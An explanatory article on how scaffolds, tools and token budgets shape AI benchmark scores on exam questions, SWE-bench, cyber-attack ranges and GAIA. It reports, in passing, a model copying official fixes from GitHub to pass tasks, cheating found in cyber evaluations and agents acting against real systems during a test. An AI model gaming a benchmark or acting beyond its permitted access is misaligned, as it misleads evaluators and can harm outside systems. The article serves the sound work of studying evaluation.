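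Reading the transcripts can catch leaks from unexpected places, but only if a reviewer, usually another model, spots them. When Wang and colleagues checked their own model-based detector against human judgements on a different medical test, every case it flagged was genuine, but it missed about one in six genuine cases. Re-marking can also deny a model credit for an answer it would have reached anyway. This matters little when only a few answers in a hundred are flagged, but on Gemini's MedQA run, re-marking would have cut the score from 99% to about 40%.

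Two older defences have proved weak. Dataset creators often include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and exclude it from training, but Han and colleagues found that people who re-uploaded the exam had sometimes removed the string. Requiring permission to download a dataset also fails once one person with access posts a copy.

Limiting the agent to a fixed collection of documents is stricter, but the agent can still find leaked answers if the questions came from that collection. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

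Outside checks are difficult because commercial agents usually show only a summary and a list of sources. Han and colleagues want developers to publish full logs where they can, and released their own. They also warn that published logs can spread the questions further. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that test runs themselves leave traces on the web that later agents can find. If so, a blocklist needs constant updating, and the same model could score differently next year.

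### What each score is evidence for

The score without tools is better evidence of what a model has learned and can work out for itself. It is also easier to compare between models, because the test conditions don't change as the web does. The public questions may still have leaked into the training data, and testing on the private set is the natural way to check for this.

The score with tools is better evidence of what people can get from the model, because most of them can give it web access. The score applies to a particular scaffold and budget, and to the web as it was on the day of the test. It is also weak evidence of how the model would do on questions whose relevant facts nobody has published.

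Han and colleagues go further and call exams of this kind fundamentally unsuitable for testing search agents. They prefer tests designed around finding information, such as BrowseComp. Their objection is right for measuring search skill, because on Humanity's Last Exam a model gets the same credit for an answer it already knew as for one it found. But it is too strong if the aim is to learn whether web access helps a model answer expert questions, which their own test with older pages suggests it does. Neither score shows that a model can do research, as Phan and colleagues noted when they released the exam, which has only questions with known answers.

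## Software repair: one model inside different coding agents

Repairing software takes a model many steps, such as finding the right file, changing it and running the code. The scaffold manages all of these steps, so it can help or hinder the model more than it can on an exam question. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test on which developers have run the same models inside many different coding agents.

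### A bug report, a repository and hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks, selected from about 90,000 code changes that programmers had proposed to 12 popular Python projects. Each task is based on a change that fixed a reported problem and came with tests for the fix. The model receives the report and all the project's files as they stood before the fix. On average, the report is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmer changed 33 lines.

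The model must produce a patch, a list of changes to the code. The evaluator applies it and runs tests the model has never seen. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed afterwards. Others passed both times, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The first experiments used no agent loop. A keyword search picked out files that resembled the bug report, and the model wrote a patch in a single attempt. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. In almost half the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing, which partly explains the low score. But even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 only the files that needed changing, it solved just 4.8%, and cutting those files down to the lines around the fix raised this only to 5.9%. The model also couldn't run its patch before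 submitting it.

Some of the hidden tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one that passes only if the code produces the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, discarded 68%, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. Most later results use Verified, though some use SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bugs that is cheaper to run.

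### What SWE-agent's interface added

The first large improvement came from a scaffold. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo in a loop with commands designed for a language model, and it solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. The same model had solved 1.3% with keyword retrieval. The paper compares its result with an earlier record of 3.8%, but that record was set by a different model, Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10.5% in SWE-agent.

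On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of tasks with retrieval, 11.0% in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% in SWE-agent. More than half of the gain therefore came from letting the model run commands and see the results, and SWE-agent's interface added the other 7 points. Yang and colleagues also report a 10.7-point advantage for the interface, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt.

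The interface has four main parts. Its search commands return a short list of matches, or a request for a narrower query if there are more than 50. A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, and a linter (a program that checks code for errors) rejects any edit that would break the syntax. The scaffold also shortens the history by reducing all but the last five outputs to one line each.

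Yang and colleagues changed these parts one at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Score on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

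The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a text-replacement command that handles multi-line changes badly. The syntax check helped because one failed edit was often followed by more. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after the first try failed.

A badly designed tool can be worse than no tool. Showing search results one at a time, as many text editors do for people, lowered the score more than removing the search commands did, because the agent stepped through every match and used up its budget or context. Showing whole files also hurt performance, because the extra text distracted the model.

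Each percentage point here represents only three tasks, so chance may account for the order of the middle rows. No interface could have fixed most of the remaining failures, and in about half of them the model's patch was wrong or too narrow.

### The 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Other teams soon built rival scaffolds, and the same model's scores began to vary more from one scaffold to another. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with retrieval to 28.3% with an agent called CodeR. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) concluded that a score depends as much on the scaffold as on the model.

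Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the most striking range of scores on Verified. Guo and colleagues list it at 33.6% in SWE-agent, 49.0% in a small scaffold from Anthropic, and between 50.8% and 53.6% in four others, of which PatchPilot scored highest. They treat the 20-point difference between the lowest and highest scores as the effect of changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed.

However, the scores come from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June and October 2024, and the lowest score is from the June version. Anthropic ran both versions in the same scaffold, and its *Model Card Addendum* lists the June version at 33.4% and the October version at 49.0%. A better model can therefore account for nearly 16 points of the 20-point difference.

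That leaves scores of 49.0% to 53.6% for the October version, a difference of 23 tasks out of 500. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) points out that Anthropic's entry and the one from OpenHands, a larger open-source agent, both specify that version, so their scores of 49.0% and 53.0% are for the same model. Scores can also differ this much between runs of nominally the same model and scaffold. GPT-4o in a scaffold called Agentless scored 33.2% in OpenAI's test but is listed at 38.8% by Guo and colleagues.

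Scaffolds still mattered in 2024, though. A Princeton leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists the October version at only 38.0%, in a run that cost $67, while PatchPilot's run cost nearly $500. With the Princeton result included, the range for a single version is 15.6 points, although some of that may be due to the difference in budget.

Agentless is the most useful of these scaffolds for seeing what the others contribute, because it has no agent loop. It takes every model through the same fixed stages of narrowing the problem down to files, then functions, then lines, writing a repair, and validating it. GPT-4o scored 38.8% in Agentless and 23.2% in SWE-agent. The October Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher in Agentless (50.8%) than in Anthropic's scaffold (49.0%), which provides a prompt, a command line and an editing tool and lets the model choose its own steps. GPT-4o apparently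 depended much more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on having the steps planned in advance.

*PatchPilot* (2025) reports a similar contrast between its own scaffold, which also follows a fixed workflow, and OpenHands, which lets the model plan. Its developers ran both scaffolds three times with GPT-4o on 45 bugs that both had previously solved. PatchPilot solved 30, 32 and 35 of the bugs, while OpenHands solved 15, 20 and 21. The two scaffolds had scored within four points of each other on SWE-bench Lite when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

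Some models do badly in an agent loop because they can't use its tools correctly. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% when Brand and Denain ran it with tools taken from SWE-agent, whereas DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt regardless of what the model knew about the bug.

For Claude Opus, Guo and colleagues give a narrower range, from 73.2% to 77.6%, but it mixes two models. The 73.2% score belongs to Opus 4 and the others to Opus 4.5. Opus 4 ranges from 67.6% to 73.2%, a gap of 5.6 points, and Opus 4.5 from 76.8% to 77.6%, a gap of 0.8 points. Both lower scores come from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that its developers made as small as they could.

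### A command line and little else

The benchmark's creators had wanted to compare models, but the leaderboard had filled up with elaborate systems built around them, so they wrote mini-SWE-agent to give every model the same command line and nothing more. According to the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, each command also runs independently, so changes the model makes to the shell session don't carry over to the next step.

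Even a scaffold this small involves choices that could affect a score. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses the structured tool calls that developers now train models to produce. Results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable, according to SWE-bench.

Guo and colleagues' figures allow a comparison between mini-SWE-agent and the scaffolds that developers used for their own announcements:

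| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold | Gap in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

The gap in points clearly shrinks as the models improve. The share of errors removed also appears to fall, but this is less certain because it depends on how much each model reasoned. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended reasoning but 74.4% with a medium amount. If we use 74.4%, the developer's scaffold removed 25% of the errors, more than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues attribute the developers' lead of two to four points to decisions about the scaffold. That seems too confident, because the reasoning settings may also differ.

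Still, simple scaffolds have come much closer to elaborate ones. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with a plain command line solved 61% as many bugs as it did in SWE-agent. Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent solved 95% as many as in Anthropic's own scaffold, and 99% as many as in OpenHands. According to Barbaste and colleagues, larger coding agents mainly add safety controls, recovery from errors, cost management and ways to extend them. People who use these products every day need those features, but the features add little to a score on a bug-fixing benchmark.

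### Three scaffolds on 642 tasks

The scores above come from different teams using different settings. In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues published a more controlled test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which revises a harder successor to SWE-bench. They ran three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, with a limit of 50 minutes per task. One scaffold was mini-SWE-agent. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

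| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of their six scaffold comparisons was statistically significant: Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. Inkling, the weakest model, did much worse in Pi than in either of the other scaffolds. Extra tools can't have been the reason, because OpenCode has them too and Inkling scored highest there.

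Dan and colleagues also calculated that the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between individual runs. The scaffold's share is tiny partly because the test used three competent agent loops and models that solved almost everything. Including a keyword-retrieval scaffold like the one from 2023 would probably have raised it a great deal.

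The differences also look larger when measured by failures. Moving Kimi K3 from Pi to OpenCode cut its failures from 26 to 15, and the same move cut Inkling's from 102 to 54. Kimi K3 scored nearly the same in Pi and mini-SWE-agent, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million per solved task in all three scaffolds.

### Failures caused by the test environment

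Some of the failures had nothing to do with the model's ability to fix bugs. Pi and OpenCode made the agent use a different copy of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) than the grader did. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt part of a project with its copy and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted all 13 as failures. Seven were Kimi K3's, five in Pi and two in OpenCode. If all seven patches were correct, the one significant difference for that model would shrink from 11 tasks to eight.

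Pi and OpenCode also failed to install on some of the older systems in the benchmark until the researchers added missing software. An evaluator who had recorded those tasks as failures would have concluded that the scaffolds or the models were worse.

The original SWE-Bench Pro had a larger fault in its grader. If an agent had sensibly updated a sample file that the hidden tests also changed, the grader could not install the tests, and the attempt failed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together failed 44 runs for this reason. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks, and in about half of these the main defect was in the grader or the environment.

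Other faults raised scores. With open internet access, one leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. This is the same problem as an agent finding exam answers through web search. The 114 false successes, on a test of 731 tasks, made a larger difference to the score than any change of scaffold in the October test.

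### Better models or a full scoreboard

The gap may have narrowed because stronger models need less help from a scaffold, or because the benchmark has run out of tasks where a scaffold could make a difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, raises both explanations. The institute compared the best agents built by outsiders with the best results from its own minimal scaffold on SWE-bench. The outside agents were consistently ahead, and their lead reached almost 40% in late 2024. This is probably a relative increase, since a lead of 40 percentage points would put the minimal scaffold far below the 49% that Anthropic got with a simple scaffold in October 2024.

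In the institute's earlier tests, the newest models in the minimal scaffold failed even to match the previous generation's best agent. The gap showed signs of narrowing in its latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or developers had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 can't show whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold or just have less room to improve. A model that solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points from any scaffold, and Opus 5 has already reached 99.4%. Inkling's larger spread fits either explanation, because it is a weaker model and also has more room to improve. The highest achievable score on Verified is probably somewhat below 100%, since Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of its tasks are flawed.

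Scores well below the maximum are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had stopped benefiting much from a fixed workflow when it was solving only half the tasks, so a ceiling can't explain that change. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports two models trained for software repair that also had plenty of room to improve. The smaller scored 59.8% in OpenHands and 62.4% in SWE-agent, and the larger scored 65.0% and 66.0%. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The three agents performed about equally well overall, and all scored only about 15% on one measure of success.

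These results favour the first explanation, but they support only the limited claim that a strong model with a command line can now organise a bug fix by itself. They don't show that scaffolds in general have stopped mattering. The kernel researchers note that their three scaffolds share the same key design choices, and suggest that doing much better may take a fundamentally different approach. Remembering code from training may also have helped the models on Verified by reducing their need for good search tools. Nearly half the tasks there come from a single project, Django, and half the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier.

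Repairing a known kind of bug in a Python project may also be unusually easy without help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a broader test of command-line work, Guo and colleagues found that the typical model's score still varied by 13.6 points between scaffolds.

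## Security tests: a low score that rose when the model was given tools

Developers and governments test whether models can find flaws in software, because both attackers and defenders could use that ability. A misleadingly low score matters more here than on a bug-fixing benchmark, since people may conclude from it that a model needs no safeguards. In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of security tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in one category. Two months later, researchers at Google gave the same model tools and reported a score of 1.00.

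### One answer, with no working

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested models on programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw. The model had to supply an input that would trigger the flaw. The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that models couldn't have memorised the answers.

The tests covered puzzles about which inputs satisfy a program's conditions, flaws in database queries, buffer overflows (in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it) and a wider mix of memory errors. Some tests gave partial credit, such as half a point for a partly solved buffer-overflow test. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times and averaged the scores.

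Most models scored 0 on the buffer-overflow and database tests. On the wider mix of memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 and the best model, Mistral Small, scored 0.24, according to Hugging Face's *exploit tests*, a data file of Meta's results. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models were not likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states", but expected the ability to grow as models got better at coding. Hugging Face's summary, *CyberSecEval 2*, repeated that conclusion.

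The test conditions explain many of the low scores. According to Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, the prompt contained the whole program and allowed the model to reply only with its answer. The model could not reason in writing, run the program or calculate anything in Python. The buffer-overflow tests depend on an exact count, so the model faced the same difficulty as Codex did when it had to answer word problems without written working. Bhatt and colleagues knew that an interpreter could help, because they mention it in the part of their paper on the misuse of code interpreters.

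### The same tests with a debugger and Python

Glazunov and Brand modelled their scaffold, Naptime, on the way a human researcher works. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt. When it reported success, a separate program checked the result.

They ran Naptime only on the two groups of tests that involve memory errors, so their results say nothing about the string puzzles or the database tests. They also reran Meta's original prompt on the same models, with up to 20 tries per test, and counted the best one. This makes it possible to compare scores with and without tools at the same number of tries. The buffer-overflow scores were:

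| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand's headline claim is an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 in Meta's paper to GPT-4 Turbo's 1.00 in Naptime. The 1.00 took 10 or 20 tries, so the claim combines the effect of the scaffold with the effect of retrying. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose about 35-fold with one try each and fivefold with 20 tries each. The ratios differ this much because the starting scores are close to zero. The absolute gain was 0.69 with one try and 0.80 with 20, so the extra tries don't account for the improvement.

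More attempts without tools would not have closed the gap either. Every success with Meta's prompt earned only half a mark, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.50 regardless of the number of attempts. On GSM8K, by contrast, Codex could make up for the lack of an interpreter by sampling 40 solutions.

The low score was also partly due to Meta's prompt, which didn't mention that the model had to find and use a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying this to Naptime's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with up to 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit too, so its tiny gain from the tools may understate what it could do.

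### A smaller gain on memory errors

On the second group of tests, Glazunov and Brand report a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. The first score is Mistral Small's and the second is GPT-4 Turbo's, so this isn't a gain for any one model. They also changed the tests themselves. They added a checking tool, AddressSanitizer, that makes memory errors easier to detect, and later removed an unintended easy solution from some of the programs. GPT-4 Turbo's scores separate these effects:

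| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Original programs | Easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's set-up, 1 try | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Better error detection, 1 try | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Better error detection, 20 tries | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 try | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 tries | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Better error detection doubled the score before the model had any tools. With one try on the corrected programs, Naptime added only 0.06 for GPT-4 Turbo and slightly lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 20 tries it added 0.23 for GPT-4 Turbo. Overall, tools greatly raised the buffer-overflow scores and moderately improved the others, mainly when the model had several tries.

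Doubling the maximum number of steps to 32 further raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with 20 tries, from about 0.60 to 0.76.

### Why the first result was a false negative

In a test for a dangerous capability, a false negative is a result that reports the ability as absent when the model has it. Suppose *c* is the score at which people would start to worry. A false negative occurs when

S(model, test scaffold, test budget, task set) < *c* ≤ S(model, attacker's scaffold, attacker's budget, task set)

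The elicitation gap is then larger than the distance between the measured score and *c*. This can easily happen if the model is tested without something that the task needs and an attacker would have. Meta's tests didn't let the model reason in writing, do calculations or run the program, and human researchers rely on all three.

An honest success therefore shows that a model can do the task, while a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator set the test up badly. Successes also need checking, because a model can pass by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

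Meta's study underestimated models' ability to solve these tests, but its broader conclusion about disruption may well have been right for early 2024. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work, partly because real research involves finding the right place to look in a large system. The low scores were still poor evidence for Meta's conclusion, because a considerably better model would have scored much the same on the test.

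In November, Willison (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 with Meta's buffer-overflow prompt even after 20 tries. One discovery by a system that experts designed doesn't show that the model could do such work reliably, but nobody could have told from a score of 0.02 that such a discovery was possible.

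Meta's next study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* by Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), cited Naptime's results and listed the lack of tools as a limitation of its own tests of how well models find security flaws. It still tested models without tools on toy programs and concluded that they offered no dramatic improvement.

### Multi-step exercises in 2026

AISI now routinely gives models tools. Its hardest tests are simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The model starts with access to part of the network and has to complete a long chain of steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

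| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

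AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the April version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones but could not complete Cooling Tower. The newer version's results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Both ranges were weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

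In the Zero Energy test, AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Despite these limits, the result is strong evidence of ability, and AISI said it supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

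### When the budget is too small

Even with the right tools, a model can fail a test that it could pass with a larger token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed under the 2.5 million token limit that AISI often uses for shorter tasks.

The same problem affects the shorter tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

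Small token budgets hide the most worrying abilities first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI estimates the length of task that a leading model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May.

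More tokens don't help with every security task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that using more tokens raised scores on Cybench, an attack benchmark, but made no meaningful difference on a defence benchmark. AISI suggests that token budgets matter most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether a flaw is real.

Making tests realistic can also make them dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one evaluation because attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The new controls are sensible, but an agent that scores lower because of them may be just as capable as before.

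### What the old scores still measure

Meta's scores are a valid record of what models did when they had to answer immediately, but they are little use for ranking the models. On the buffer-overflow tests with 20 tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same in Meta's results, at 0.19 and 0.20, while in Naptime they scored 0.21 and 1.00. GPT-3.5 Turbo also appeared far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.02 in Meta's results. Glazunov and Brand attribute this gap to the GPT models giving more varied answers, which made them more likely to get a half-mark by chance.

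A score known to be too low can still be useful if the test conditions stay the same. AISI keeps its 2.5 million token limit partly to compare new models with old ones, and says that the limit understates what they can do. But the limit also affects the measured trend. Over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Ordinary users and skilled attackers

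Scores like Naptime's may overstate the danger, because few people have a scaffold built by professional security researchers or would run a model 20 times. Wan and colleagues' study gives this objection some support. In it, novices and experts attempted hacking challenges with Llama 3 405B, a Meta model, as an assistant. The model gave them no statistically significant advantage over having a search engine, although the study could have detected only a large effect.

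Counting the best of many tries can also inflate a score. A model with an independent 20% chance of success on each try has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries. Real gains are usually smaller because tries aren't independent. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found that agents which failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again unless they received feedback.

The reply is that a safety test has to consider what skilled attackers could do, not just ordinary users. Skilled attackers can write their own scaffolds, and can keep trying if each attempt is cheap. *CT0* criticises developers for leaving out the details needed to reproduce their best-of-many scores, but accepts such scores as legitimate upper bounds for managing risk.

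Expertise and money are also becoming less of a barrier. Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* reports that the model's solutions of Zero Energy cost a median of $168, and that the models built or repaired their own tools. Members of the public can't use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

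The objection is stronger for attacks on a live network than for finding flaws in code. Someone who has a copy of a program can test it privately as often as they like, so a best-of-20 score is a reasonable measure of what they could achieve. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the people guarding it, and AISI's ranges don't penalise models for setting off alarms.

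## Controlled comparisons: how much of a score is due to the scaffold

To find out how much of a score is due to the scaffold, a researcher has to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. When Dan and colleagues did this for software repair, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. On questions for general-purpose assistants, however, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points. On long software tasks, two commercial coding agents did no better than general-purpose scaffolds.

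### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for AI assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to fit a prediction to the results.

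The simplest scaffold was ReAct, the basic agent loop. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives one model three roles. As planner it writes a short list of steps, as actor it carries them out with tools, and as rater it accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

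Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold. These are the scores on the middle level, Level 2, leaving out runs that a software bug ended early:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
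| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

The headline result is that Opus scored 28 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold than in the ReAct loop. The size of this gap depends on how one counts runs that were ended by a bug. When a Claude model failed to fetch a web page, Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error that ended the run. This happened in 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and in none of its ReAct runs. If those 43 runs count as failures, Opus's score with the scaffold is 69.8% and the gap shrinks to 14 points.

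Starace regards 28 points as the corrected value, but the true figure is probably between 14 and 28. The bug tended to occur after the scaffold had removed older material from the context, which happens in long runs. Long runs are more likely on hard questions, so leaving them out probably made the remaining set a little easier.

The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the loop and the tools together. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with identical tools differ by only 1.3 points.

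### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less to more capable models. On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On Level 2, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest Claude model. Starace rejected the prediction and concluded that the elicitation gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

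The evidence for that rejection comes mostly from the ReAct runs, which used different tools. Comparing only the planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds gives Level 2 gaps of 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, the order Starace predicted. GPT-5.5's gap is also small, at 4.3 points. Gemini is the exception among the stronger models, with a gap of 11 points.

More likely, the way a scaffold arranged the steps had little effect on most of the strong models, but some of them scored much lower when it gave them less suitable tools. That would fit the evidence from software repair, where strong models needed little more than a command line. But we can't tell how much of Opus's drop in score in the ReAct loop came from the browser, because Starace never ran that loop with the search tool.

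The models also ran with extended reasoning turned off. Starace had planned to leave it on but found in pilot runs that its cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace extended reasoning, so the gains from planning might be smaller with reasoning on.

Starace also predicted that planning ahead would help with questions that came with a document to read. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and the effect disappeared when Starace left out the runs affected by the bug. The test was weak, though, because it had only 16 questions, and on Level 2 both GPT-5.5 and Gemini had already answered every one of them correctly in the ReAct loop.

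### When the best scaffold depends on the model

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. The formula of Ge and colleagues, which simply adds a scaffold's ability to a model's, leaves this out. Allowing for interaction adds one more term:

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ + γₘₛ − βⱼ)

γₘₛ is positive when model *m* and scaffold *s* work well together and negative when they don't. Starace found that adding these terms clearly improved the fit to the GAIA results (p < 0.0001), whether or not the runs affected by the bug were included.

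Two of the interactions barely depend on the bug. Compared with the ReAct loop, the planner-executor scaffold multiplied Gemini's odds of success by about 3 and Haiku's by about 0.4. Haiku may have done worse because the planner-executor has no step for revising a bad plan, whereas a rater can send the work back.

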